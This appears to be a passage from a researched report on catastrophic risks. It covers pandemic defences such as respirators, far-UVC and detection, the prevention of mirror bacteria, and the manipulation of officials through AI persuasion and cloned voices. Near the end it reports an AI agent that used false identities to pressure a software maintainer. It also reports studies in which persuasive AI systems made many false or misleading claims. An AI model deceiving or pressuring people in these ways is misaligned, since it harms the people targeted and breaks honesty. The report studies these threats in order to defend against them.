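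Current stockpiles fall well short. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, which would give 50 million essential workers one a day for less than 11 days, and several states have been discarding the masks they bought in 2020. Even a larger supply of N95s might not be enough, because an analysis cited by ALLFED found that they would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu. The US government bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, or about one for every six workers RAND classes as vital. Patel and colleagues knew of no large stockpile of the valveless kind their plan requires.

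### Can stacked defenses stop an outbreak?

RAND's plan keeps some people at work while everyone else shelters. To end an outbreak without a lockdown, defenders would have to bring the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. For measles, the most infectious disease known, the usual estimate is 12 to 18 in a population without immunity.

Buterin expects the countermeasures in his reply to *AI 2027* to contain even measles. He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 if infected people quarantine immediately, and boosting the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he puts the combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x". His factors are illustrations, not trial results.

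Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would lower the average number of people each measles case infects to between 0.7 and 1.0, just enough to stop the outbreak from growing. A factor of 10 would leave that number between 1.2 and 1.8, and the outbreak would continue.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each defense reaches all transmission. Suppose that a defense cuts transmission by a factor *k* where it operates, but that only a share *c* of transmission happens there. The overall cut is then

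1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*).

If clean air cuts transmission fourfold in offices, shops and schools, but half of all infections happen in homes without it, the overall cut is only 1.6-fold. Even perfectly clean air in those places would cut transmission at most twofold overall. Similarly, if half of all infections come from people who ignore their test results, the threefold cut from quarantine shrinks to 1.5-fold.

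| Assumption | Combined cut in transmission | Reproduction number for measles |
|---|---|---|
| All three defenses work everywhere | 18-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Buterin's lower estimate | 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Quarantine covers half of transmission | 9-fold | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Clean air covers half of transmission | 7.2-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Both cover only half | 3.6-fold | 3.3 to 5.0 |

An outbreak with a reproduction number slightly above 1 is far less dangerous than one at 15 because it grows more slowly. If each infected person infects others after about 12 days, as in measles, infections double every three days at a reproduction number of 15. At 1.5, they would double about every 20 days and grow about 30-fold in 100 days, which leaves time for a vaccine. There is less time if the disease passes on more quickly. Influenza often spreads just 2.5 days after infection, so even at a reproduction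 number of 1.5, infections would double about 23 times in 100 days, a roughly ten-million-fold rise.

### Far-UVC light

The main attraction of germicidal light is that it works in any room with lamps, whatever the people there do. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometers. It inactivates viruses and bacteria, but proteins in the outer layer of skin and in the film of tears absorb most of it before it reaches living cells.

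According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter of far-UVC light reduces the infectious pathogens in air or on surfaces by about 90 percent. A US guideline allows skin to receive up to 478 millijoules per square centimeter a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 millijoule per square centimeter a minute, so lamps within this limit could achieve a 90 percent reduction every minute or two. The international guideline he cites is about 20 times stricter.

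The safety evidence was promising but thin when Esvelt reviewed it in 2022. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure, and a volunteer whose skin received a dose far above the guidelines had only slight bronzing. Esvelt wanted independent laboratories to repeat such studies and examine effects on open wounds and the skin's natural bacteria before anyone raised the exposure limits.

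In 2022 nobody had measured how much the lamps reduce disease transmission, even in animals. Esvelt proposed a year-long trial that would install lamps at many sites of the same organization, switch them on at a random half and test the occupants for infections. He thought widespread lamps might have stopped the original COVID-19 virus without other measures, but would probably fail alone against something as contagious as measles. When two people talk face to face, droplets pass between them in about a second, and lamps running at the US limit would inactivate only about 5 percent of the pathogens in that time. Much brighter lights that switch on when someone speaks or coughs might solve this, but the LEDs they require had to become about 50 times more efficient to compete on price.

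Lamps were also expensive, at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters, according to Esvelt. RAND allows 100 square meters for each of its 16 million vital workers, so lighting their workplaces at that price would cost $160 billion to $320 billion a year, compared with a one-time $1 billion for portable filters. Unless lamps become much cheaper, filters are better for an emergency stockpile. A business might still install lamps to reduce ordinary sick leave, and those lamps would already be running when a new disease arrived.

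### A pandemic without symptoms

Lockdowns and respirators don't help until someone raises the alarm. Doctors first reported an unusual cluster of AIDS cases in 1981, but HIV had been spreading since at least 1959. In RAND's silent scenario, infected people carry an airborne disease for months or years before they show symptoms. Patel and colleagues assume that infections double every 1.6 days without restrictions, an estimate from China after it abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. At that rate, a single case would grow to half the US population by day 44.

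They want to detect the pathogen before it has infected 1 percent of the population, which would happen around day 35. Two systems would look for it:

- Volunteers around the country would provide 10,000 nasal swabs a day. Laboratories would pool them and sequence about 515 million long fragments of genetic material daily, at a cost of roughly $129 million a year.
- Ten major international airports would provide wastewater from aircraft. Laboratories would sequence about 90 billion short fragments daily, for roughly $131 million a year.

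Computers would then search for sequences that match nothing known and keep appearing day after day. The study's published summary lists 16 million long and 145 billion short fragments, figures that do not match these calculations. The volumes, and the costs that depend on them, are therefore very rough.

Even timely detection would come too late for many. If the disease were detected when 1 percent of Americans were infected, 3.4 million people would already have it, and the study assumes that it kills everyone it infects. Unless the spread slowed, half the population would be infected nine days later. If a lockdown immediately lengthened the doubling time to that of the fast scenario, reaching half would take about 19 days instead. In that time the country would have to get respirators and air filters to every vital workplace and persuade people to use them, perhaps even at home, since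 nobody could tell who was infected.

The decision to act might be the weakest part of the defense. Sequencing can show that something new is spreading but not, by itself, how deadly it is. Officials would have to shut down a country in which nobody seemed ill. Patel and colleagues assume an immediate shutdown. This lets them test the equipment separately from human behavior, but their results do not show whether a real government would react in time. Air filters and lamps already running would slow the spread if officials hesitated, though not between people in close contact.

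### How likely is a pandemic this bad?

Patel and colleagues are not confident that either of their hypothetical pathogens is biologically possible. They chose extreme values to build in a safety margin.

They also list AI among the technologies that could make deliberate misuse of biology easier. The best direct test so far is a randomized trial, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. Few people in either group completed the core set of tasks, and the completion rates did not differ significantly, although the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since, or about how much AI helps people with training.

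In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that published arguments do not justify high estimates of the chance of human extinction from engineered pandemics. There are good reasons for doubt. To kill everyone, a disease would have to be extremely contagious, almost always fatal and hard to detect, and it would also have to reach people who were hiding from it. A high death rate frightens people into avoiding each other, which slows the spread. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and European societies survived. Few attackers want to release a disease that would also kill their own side.

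These points are much stronger evidence against extinction than against a pandemic that kills tens of millions, and respirators are worth buying for the smaller disaster. The Federation of American Scientists cites a chance of 4 to 11 percent or more of another pandemic in the next 20 years. Buying RAND's respirators and filters four times over that period, at the highest price, would cost the United States $7.2 billion. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Even if the chance of a pandemic is only 4 percent, the purchase would pay for itself if the equipment saved about 14,000 lives in such a pandemic, compared with the more than one million Americans killed by COVID-19.

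The sceptics' case also depends on people being able to isolate themselves. A disease that passes only from person to person cannot reach an island that turns away every ship, or a household that meets nobody. RAND's plan for the fast scenario relies on this too, because vital workers would remove their respirators to eat and sleep at home or outdoors. A pathogen that multiplied in the environment could make those places unsafe.

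## Why might mirror bacteria leave no way to recover?

Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and scientists generally expect that nobody could for at least a decade. If they escaped from a laboratory, they might infect people, animals and plants, and also multiply in soil and water, where no quarantine could contain them. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria see no reliable way to repair the damage afterwards, so they want nobody to build them.

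### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts, but a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars.

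Handedness matters because living things work largely by fitting molecules together. An enzyme that breaks down a natural protein often cannot bind to the mirror version. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it. Some small molecules, such as water and carbon dioxide, have no handedness because they are identical to their mirror images.

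A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Given suitable food, it would grow as well as its natural counterpart. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. It will exist only if someone makes it, unless it already lives somewhere undiscovered.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that the mismatch with natural life could free mirror bacteria from most of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Some scientists once thought this mismatch would make such organisms safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024 Church was one of 38 scientists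 who warned that it could harm them.

They claim that the immune systems of people, animals and plants may fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which could then cause lethal infections. They also claim that natural viruses and predators may fail to control mirror bacteria in the environment. A 299-page technical report sets out the case in detail, and the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) describes it as the first in-depth analysis of the risks. Most of the 38 were sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They became deeply concerned, although they describe their analysis as "necessarily uncertain".

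### Would the immune system notice?

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small wounds and the linings of the mouth, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. Innate defenses respond first, by recognizing molecules that many kinds of bacteria share. Adaptive defenses, such as antibodies, take longer. To produce them, immune cells usually have to cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces to other cells. Many of these steps depend on the handedness of the bacteria's molecules.

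Experiments with mirror molecules support the concern about adaptive defenses. Adamala and colleagues cite studies in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting step and did not reliably trigger antibodies. In the conference talk *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, Stamper (2026) reported that published studies generally find weak or no immune responses, and that nobody has reported a robust antibody response to a complex mirror protein. Most of the data come from older studies whose samples may have contained some natural amino acids. These could provoke an immune response, so the true response to mirror proteins may be even weaker than measured.

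Other defenses might still work. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, lists antimicrobial peptides and complement, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes, though how well either would work is uncertain. Immune cells also attack bacteria with reactive forms of oxygen, whose chemical effects do not depend on handedness. Kamat (2025) suggested in *Mirror Image Biology*, a set of slides for a September 2025 workshop, that such defenses would remain effective but might be slower.

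Nobody has tested an immune system against a whole mirror bacterium, so the prediction of uncontrolled, fatal infection is inferred, partly from weak immune responses to single molecules and partly from human disease. Sweere suggests that infections might resemble those of people with severe immune deficiencies, who can develop invasive disease despite treatment. According to slides from the same workshop, which the National Academies hosted, the bacteria might cause chronic infection if they evaded only part of the immune system and could cause fatal sepsis if they evaded all of it.

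Reversed molecules could also handicap the bacteria. British science advisers have noted that a mirror structure might disrupt some of the mechanisms microbes use to infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, argues that they would be extremely dangerous even without toxins or other specialized means of attack. A host is a mild, nutrient-rich place to grow, and if the immune system doesn't clear the bacteria, their unchecked growth can itself do the damage. The handicap would therefore matter much less if the immune system failed.

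### Would mirror bacteria survive outdoors?

Viruses called phages kill large numbers of bacteria. A phage reproduces by using its host's molecular machinery, which in a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness, so phages should be unable to reproduce there. Nobody has tested this, but it follows closely from well-established biology. Microbes that swallow bacteria may also be unable to digest mirror ones, but this is less certain, and Adamala and colleagues say only that mirror bacteria "may" resist many of these predators. Mirror bacteria may also resist most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce.

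Despite these advantages, a mirror bacterium would face a shortage of food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues reply that many ordinary bacteria grow well without handed nutrients, and that many natural environments and hosts contain enough nutrients without handedness to support growth. However, the growth experiments used natural bacteria in the laboratory, where they did not have to compete with established microbes as they would in a lake or a field.

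A population of bacteria grows if its members divide faster than they die. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a lake divide once a day and that phages and predators kill them equally fast, so their number stays constant. If mirror bacteria divided half as fast because food was scarce, but died only a quarter as fast, their number would double every four days. If scarce food instead cut their division to a tenth of the ordinary rate, they would die out. Nobody knows how fast mirror bacteria would divide or die, and both rates would vary from place to place.

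This uncertainty came up repeatedly at the National Academies workshop. In the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the microbiologist Karl Thompson says that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that opinions vary. Participants asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature and whether natural predators could eat them. Two of them, Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams, warned of survivorship bias, since biologists draw their lessons from organisms that exist today and the fossil record is full of organisms that failed.

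In a *Science* news story, the biochemist Andrew Ellington had already criticized the 2024 warning, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. At the workshop, he noted that opinions varied widely on how an immune system would respond.

Much of the recent discussion is also not independent of the original warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 of the 38 scientists, paid for the workshop and sponsored the session at which Stamper and Sweere spoke. The fund gave critics a platform, and the proceedings record individual opinions rather than a consensus. But experts voicing the same concern at several events is weaker evidence if one group funded them all.

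The case for caution holds even if mirror bacteria would be less dangerous than in the worst case. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium that could infect fewer species and invade only some ecosystems might still cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

### Why the damage would last

An ordinary epidemic fades as it runs out of people to infect, and people can speed this up by staying apart. Bacteria that grow in soil and water would keep infecting people even when there were few patients. Suppose everyone faced a 2 percent risk of infection from the environment each year. After 50 years, only about 36 percent would have escaped infection, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Those who remained would still face a 2 percent risk each year, because other people's deaths would not remove the bacteria from the soil, and avoiding other people would do little to reduce that risk.

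Recovery would be harder still because mirror bacteria could infect many species. A vaccine for people would not protect cattle or wheat. The immune systems of invertebrates and plants are less well understood than those of vertebrates, but they seem to have similar weaknesses, so the same organism might attack crops and the insects that pollinate them. Infected animals could carry the bacteria to new regions and sustain them where they could not survive in soil or water. Clearing the bacteria from one species would help only temporarily if others kept reinfecting it, and any extinctions would be permanent.

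Mirror bacteria would also evolve as they spread. A treatment that worked against the original strain might fail against its descendants, which would by then live in many different environments.

Whether the harm from mirror bacteria would be permanent depends heavily on the claim about the environment, while their lethality depends mainly on the claim about immune systems. If the bacteria could not survive outdoors or circulate among wild animals and plants, doctors and farmers would face a terrible disease, but they might still eradicate it. The open questions about food and predators therefore matter as much as those about immunity, though they would be harder to settle in a laboratory.

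### What could countermeasures save?

Some treatments would probably work on individual patients. Most antibiotics bind to targets of a particular handedness, and *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* uses computer models to show how they bind less tightly to the mirror-image versions. But a few antibiotics have no handedness or contain both mirror-image forms, and WHO expects these to remain usable. Chemists could also develop new drugs against mirror bacteria. WHO thinks vaccines should be possible too, if developers attach fragments of the bacterium to a carrier that the immune system recognizes.

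These products would face the same delays in development, manufacturing and distribution as any pandemic medicine, and the bacteria might become resistant to them. Even if they all worked, they would protect only the people who received them. Adamala and colleagues also consider crops engineered to resist infection and mirror phages that would kill the bacteria in the wild. They judge both very unlikely to stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them widely enough across the world's ecosystems. WHO also considers it probably impossible to provide countermeasures for every affected species and for the environment.

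Keeping mirror bacteria out of people's lungs would be harder than in an ordinary pandemic. Patel and colleagues at RAND consider a pathogen that replicates and persists in the environment, as well as a fast pandemic and a silent one. When a pathogen comes from soil or water, only the person breathing it in wears a respirator, so protection is 200-fold, compared with 40,000-fold in their plan for the fast pandemic. Workers could no longer safely take off their respirators outdoors, and vaccinating people would not remove the source of infection.

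People could instead shelter in sealed buildings that take in only filtered air. A high-efficiency filter removes 99.97 percent of the particles it is tested on, which would cut exposure more than 3,000-fold. If just 1 percent of the incoming air leaked in unfiltered around the doors, the reduction would shrink to about 100-fold. The occupants would also need clean water and food grown under similar protection, and they would have to stay inside indefinitely. In the earlier formula, shelters would reduce *D*, the damage, by saving some people who would otherwise die. They would barely raise *r*, the share of the damage that people later restore, because a few sealed communities would not restore the society that was lost. Shelters might still prevent extinction, which is a strong reason to study them.

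The best chance to contain mirror bacteria would come just after an escape, while they occupied a small area. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test for reversed molecules. The test might help investigators find a leak, but they would still have to look in the right place before wind, water or animals carried the bacteria further.

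Laboratories could also try to prevent an escape by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. Adamala and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard. It would also not protect against someone who deliberately removed the dependence or repeated the work without it.

### RAND's strategy of prevention

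If neither *D* nor *r* can change much, defenders have to reduce *p*, the probability that anyone creates the organism. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) base their plan on this conclusion in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, another RAND study. They take the scientists' assessment seriously without re-examining the biology, and treat the possibility of such harm as sufficient reason to plan.

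Kalra and colleagues reject two common ways of governing a new technology. Adaptive governance starts with light rules and tightens them as evidence of danger appears, but they think it provides little protection against mirror bacteria because there are few reliable early warning signs. Reactive governance responds only after harm occurs, but containing a mirror organism or defending against it may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds in creating one.

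Kalra and colleagues still want some preparation for failure, but they advise US policymakers to treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies", a limited backup to prevention. Their account of why people might build mirror life suggests one reason for the limits. Some might believe they can control the risks, or want a controllable biological weapon. A large program of cures and shelters could make both the risks and the weapon seem more controllable, and rival countries might mistake it for preparation to use such a weapon. Adamala and colleagues would keep research on countermeasures open and international for the sake of trust, and would not allow it to produce mirror bacteria or their key precursors.

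The plan relies mainly on cooperation. The United States would first work with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and norms, then promote restraint more widely through incentives, monitoring and verification. It would commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so. Kalra and colleagues warn against secrecy and against working only with allies, because either could provoke the competition they want to avoid.

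Some researchers support adaptive governance. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* presents a commentary by David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel, who propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which researchers would stop and reassess the risks. Low-risk work would continue between the gates. Like critics of adaptive governance, Gillum and his co-authors would restrict work on self-replicating systems, but the two sides disagree about whether the milestones before that point would give enough warning. The gates could work if progress came in visible steps, but would fail if the last steps came quickly or in private.

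### Can everyone agree not to build it?

International bodies have moved toward prevention without making any binding rule. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called, at least in a draft report, for an international precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, but that it would have no enforcement mechanism. In a February 2026 document, WHO finds catastrophic harm plausible and the likely benefits few. It quotes the scientists' call not to create mirror organisms but issues no ban. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that in some scenarios mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". It recommends defining red lines and suggests a dedicated global forum.

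National governments have done less. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues reported in July 2026 that governments had not yet set out policy responses.

Scientists also disagree about how much research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit certain precursors of a mirror bacterium but want no new limits on most work with mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. At the workshop, Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that promotes science diplomacy, argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). He also thought public narratives could go beyond what the science supports.

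A few researchers still see reasons to build mirror bacteria. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a lecture that presented new drugs and materials as benefits of mirror life and gave estimates of their economic value. Other researchers expect chemists to get most of these benefits without a living organism. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concludes that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

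There is probably time to reach an agreement. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, and that experts expected the technical obstacles to take another 10 to 30 years to overcome. AI could shorten that time, although current models predict the behavior of mirror components poorly because they have little data to learn from, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

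Charo's experience with gene editing shows how a voluntary pause can fail. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit advised against heritable changes to human embryos until there was a "societal consensus", which they did not define. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted edited embryos in women anyway. Charo thinks closer cooperation among regulators, academies and professional societies might have stopped him. His experiment affected a handful of people, but a single breach of a ban on mirror bacteria could affect everyone.

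The risk that someone will break such a ban depends heavily on how many people are able to. Suppose that 50 laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and that each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so within a decade. The chance that at least one would do it is about 40 percent, compared with about 5 percent if only five laboratories had the ability. Adamala and colleagues therefore want building one to require several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and they suggest that governments consider monitoring purchases of specialized materials.

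This remedy is a form of denial of means, which prevents anyone, whether a curious biologist or a terrorist, from obtaining what an attack requires. It does not involve recovering from an attack or pursuing the attacker. But it depends on funders, suppliers and regulators continuing to refuse money, materials and permission for decades, and an attacker who could not evade them might try to influence them instead.

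## How easily could an attacker manipulate the officials who matter?

Many defenses depend on a few officials, and an attacker who can't get past a defense may be able to persuade or trick an official into dropping it. In experiments with short text conversations, AI systems change ordinary people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. These experiments don't show that AI could talk an official into a disastrous decision. But impersonators don't have to win an argument. Mexican authorities say a group obtained large sums by using cloned voices to pose as judges and governors.

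### Why a few people are worth more than many machines

Controlling a general who can authorize force, or a governor who can declare that an emergency is over, gives an attacker more power than taking over a computer does, because thousands of people have a duty to follow that official's lawful orders.

A single decision by an official can undo much of other people's work. Suppose infections double every three days without restrictions and halve every week with them. If a minister lifts the restrictions two weeks early, the country will end those two weeks with about 100 times as many infections as if the restrictions had stayed in place.

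Machines are also easier to restore than officials. Maersk's staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs in ten days, but there is no equivalent procedure for a manipulated minister. Colleagues may take months to notice that a minister is serving someone else, and reversing the minister's decision may require that same minister's signature.

Attackers may target people more often as software becomes harder to break. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in July 2025 expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also to make impersonation and other attacks on human trust more effective.

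### Persuasion, deception, bribery and coercion

Persuasion changes what an official believes is right. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in the mid-1980s without having to reverse her views, because she already opposed US policy in Central America and they appealed to that. She became the senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and passed secrets to Havana, without a salary from Cuba, until her arrest in 2001.

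An attacker can deceive officials without changing their aims by giving them false information, often about who is asking. In early 2026, attackers posed as support staff for the messaging app Signal to take over the accounts of German politicians, officials and journalists. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) names a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service among the victims and describes digital traces that point to Russia. According to *Avertisment FBI* (Știrile ProTV, 2026), US agencies warned that June of a similar campaign against officials and military personnel, which they attributed to groups linked to Russian intelligence.

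A bribed official knows the act is wrong and does it for the reward. Leonard Francis, a contractor who serviced US Navy ships in Asia, pleaded guilty in 2015 to bribing naval officers. In return for the bribes, officers gave him classified ship schedules and helped steer ships to ports where his company could overcharge.

An attacker can coerce officials by making it dangerous for them to refuse. In April 2025, prosecutors in the State of Mexico accused five people, several of them current or former local officials, of extortion on behalf of the cartel La Familia Michoacana. The alleged victims included municipal authorities and shopkeepers, according to TV Azteca's *Capturan a exfuncionarios por extorsiones en Edomex*. Prosecutors also suspect two of the accused of using extortion to influence who received public works contracts.

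A call to a known number can expose an impersonator, auditors can look for a bribe, and police can protect a threatened official. Persuasion is harder to detect because there may be no false caller or secret payment to find, and the persuaded official will defend the decision sincerely.

### What the persuasion experiments found

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

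The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. The researchers estimate that the most effective combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than many people fear. Giving a model information about a participant's views and background added less than half a point on average, while instructing it to supply facts and evidence added about two points compared with telling it to be persuasive. The most persuasive systems were also less accurate, and the fact-checking system rated nearly 30 percent of their claims as false or misleading. An attacker might not need the largest models, because extra training made a small, freely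 available one at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

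| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

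The last experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

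### Would it work on an official?

The participants in these experiments were ordinary adults taking paid online surveys. Changing their minds about a policy had no consequences for them, and the most they could give away was £1. An official deciding whether to use force has much more reason to resist, and also has legal duties and advisers who can check the facts.

Even in ordinary people, a change of opinion does not reliably predict behavior. In experiments with 14,779 participants, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could persuade people to sign real petitions and donate money. However, they found no evidence of a correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. We therefore cannot convert a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale into a probability that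 a minister will sign an order.

It's also unclear how much expertise would help. In the comparison with debaters and other human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants didn't have a staff to advise them, as a minister does.

Getting access to officials may be a bigger obstacle. The median political conversation with skilled persuaders lasted 14 minutes, and few strangers get that long with a minister. The human persuaders were strangers too, so the results don't show that AI could out-argue an adviser the official has trusted for years.

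Unlike the researchers, an attacker can look for an official who is already wavering and wait until advisers are absent or time is short. If the official only has to be convinced for an hour, it may not matter that persuasion fades over months, although the fading would matter to an attacker who wanted to change the official's values permanently.

The attacker can also try many times. Suppose any of 50 officials could take the action it wants, and it approaches each of them four times. If each approach has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. If only one particular official could take the action, four approaches would have just a 4 percent chance. Both figures assume that nobody reports a suspicious approach, but one official who does can warn all the others.

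The experiments make it plausible that AI could tip a wavering official, but they provide no basis for estimating how often.

### Cloned voices

Impersonation takes an attacker less time than persuasion, and an official's sense of duty can make impersonation easier. An official who would dismiss a stranger's argument may still obey what sounds like an order from a superior.

In mid-June 2025, someone using an AI-generated imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through Signal. The impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to a State Department cable cited in TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*. The department told its diplomatic posts about the attempt, suggested that staff warn outside partners, and opened an investigation. It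 reported no harm but withheld the contents of the messages and the recipients' names, according to Observador's *Utilizou inteligência artificial para se fazer passar por Marco Rubio* (2025).

A case in Mexico appears to have gone much further. On 6 October 2026, a judge ordered a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard to stand trial for extortion and sent them to prison until then, according to Vanguardia's *Cae ex tesorero de Fausto Vallejo por extorsión con IA*. The security ministry alleges that since 2021 they had posed as Supreme Court justices, governors, mayors and presidential staff, and had used AI to imitate voices. They cited orders from above and asked for money, a government job or a contract, according to Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices*. The ministry says they obtained "substantial amounts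 of money". La Razón's *Extesorero estatal arma red para clonar voces de góbers, alcaldes* (2026) reports that their victims included politicians as well as business people.

No court has convicted the suspects. The group also allegedly used threats and drew on the former treasurer's contacts and knowledge of government, so it's hard to tell how much the cloned voices helped. Still, requests for jobs and contracts are attempts to misuse public office, and the alleged scheme ran for about five years before the arrests.

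Professional duties don't reliably prevent this kind of fraud. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that the two impersonations helped trick the bank Fideuram into transferring $108 million, of which about €36 million remained unrecovered. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom video call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped take US$3.8 million from a victim. Banks can sometimes recover stolen money, but if a government were deceived into launching a missile strike, it could not undo the harm.

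In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

The simplest protection, which costs almost nothing, is for an official to hang up and call the supposed superior back on a number the office already has. This works however good the imitation is, as long as the attacker does not also control that line and the official calls back even when the caller sounds senior and impatient.

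### An assistant loyal to the official

Calling back to confirm a caller's identity doesn't protect an official against a persuasive argument. To help with persuasion, Vitalik Buterin proposes giving the official a loyal AI assistant that runs on their own device. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. Buterin expects an assistant to help even if it is somewhat less capable than the attacker's AI, because the official would no longer face the persuader alone. In his experience, many decision-makers are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

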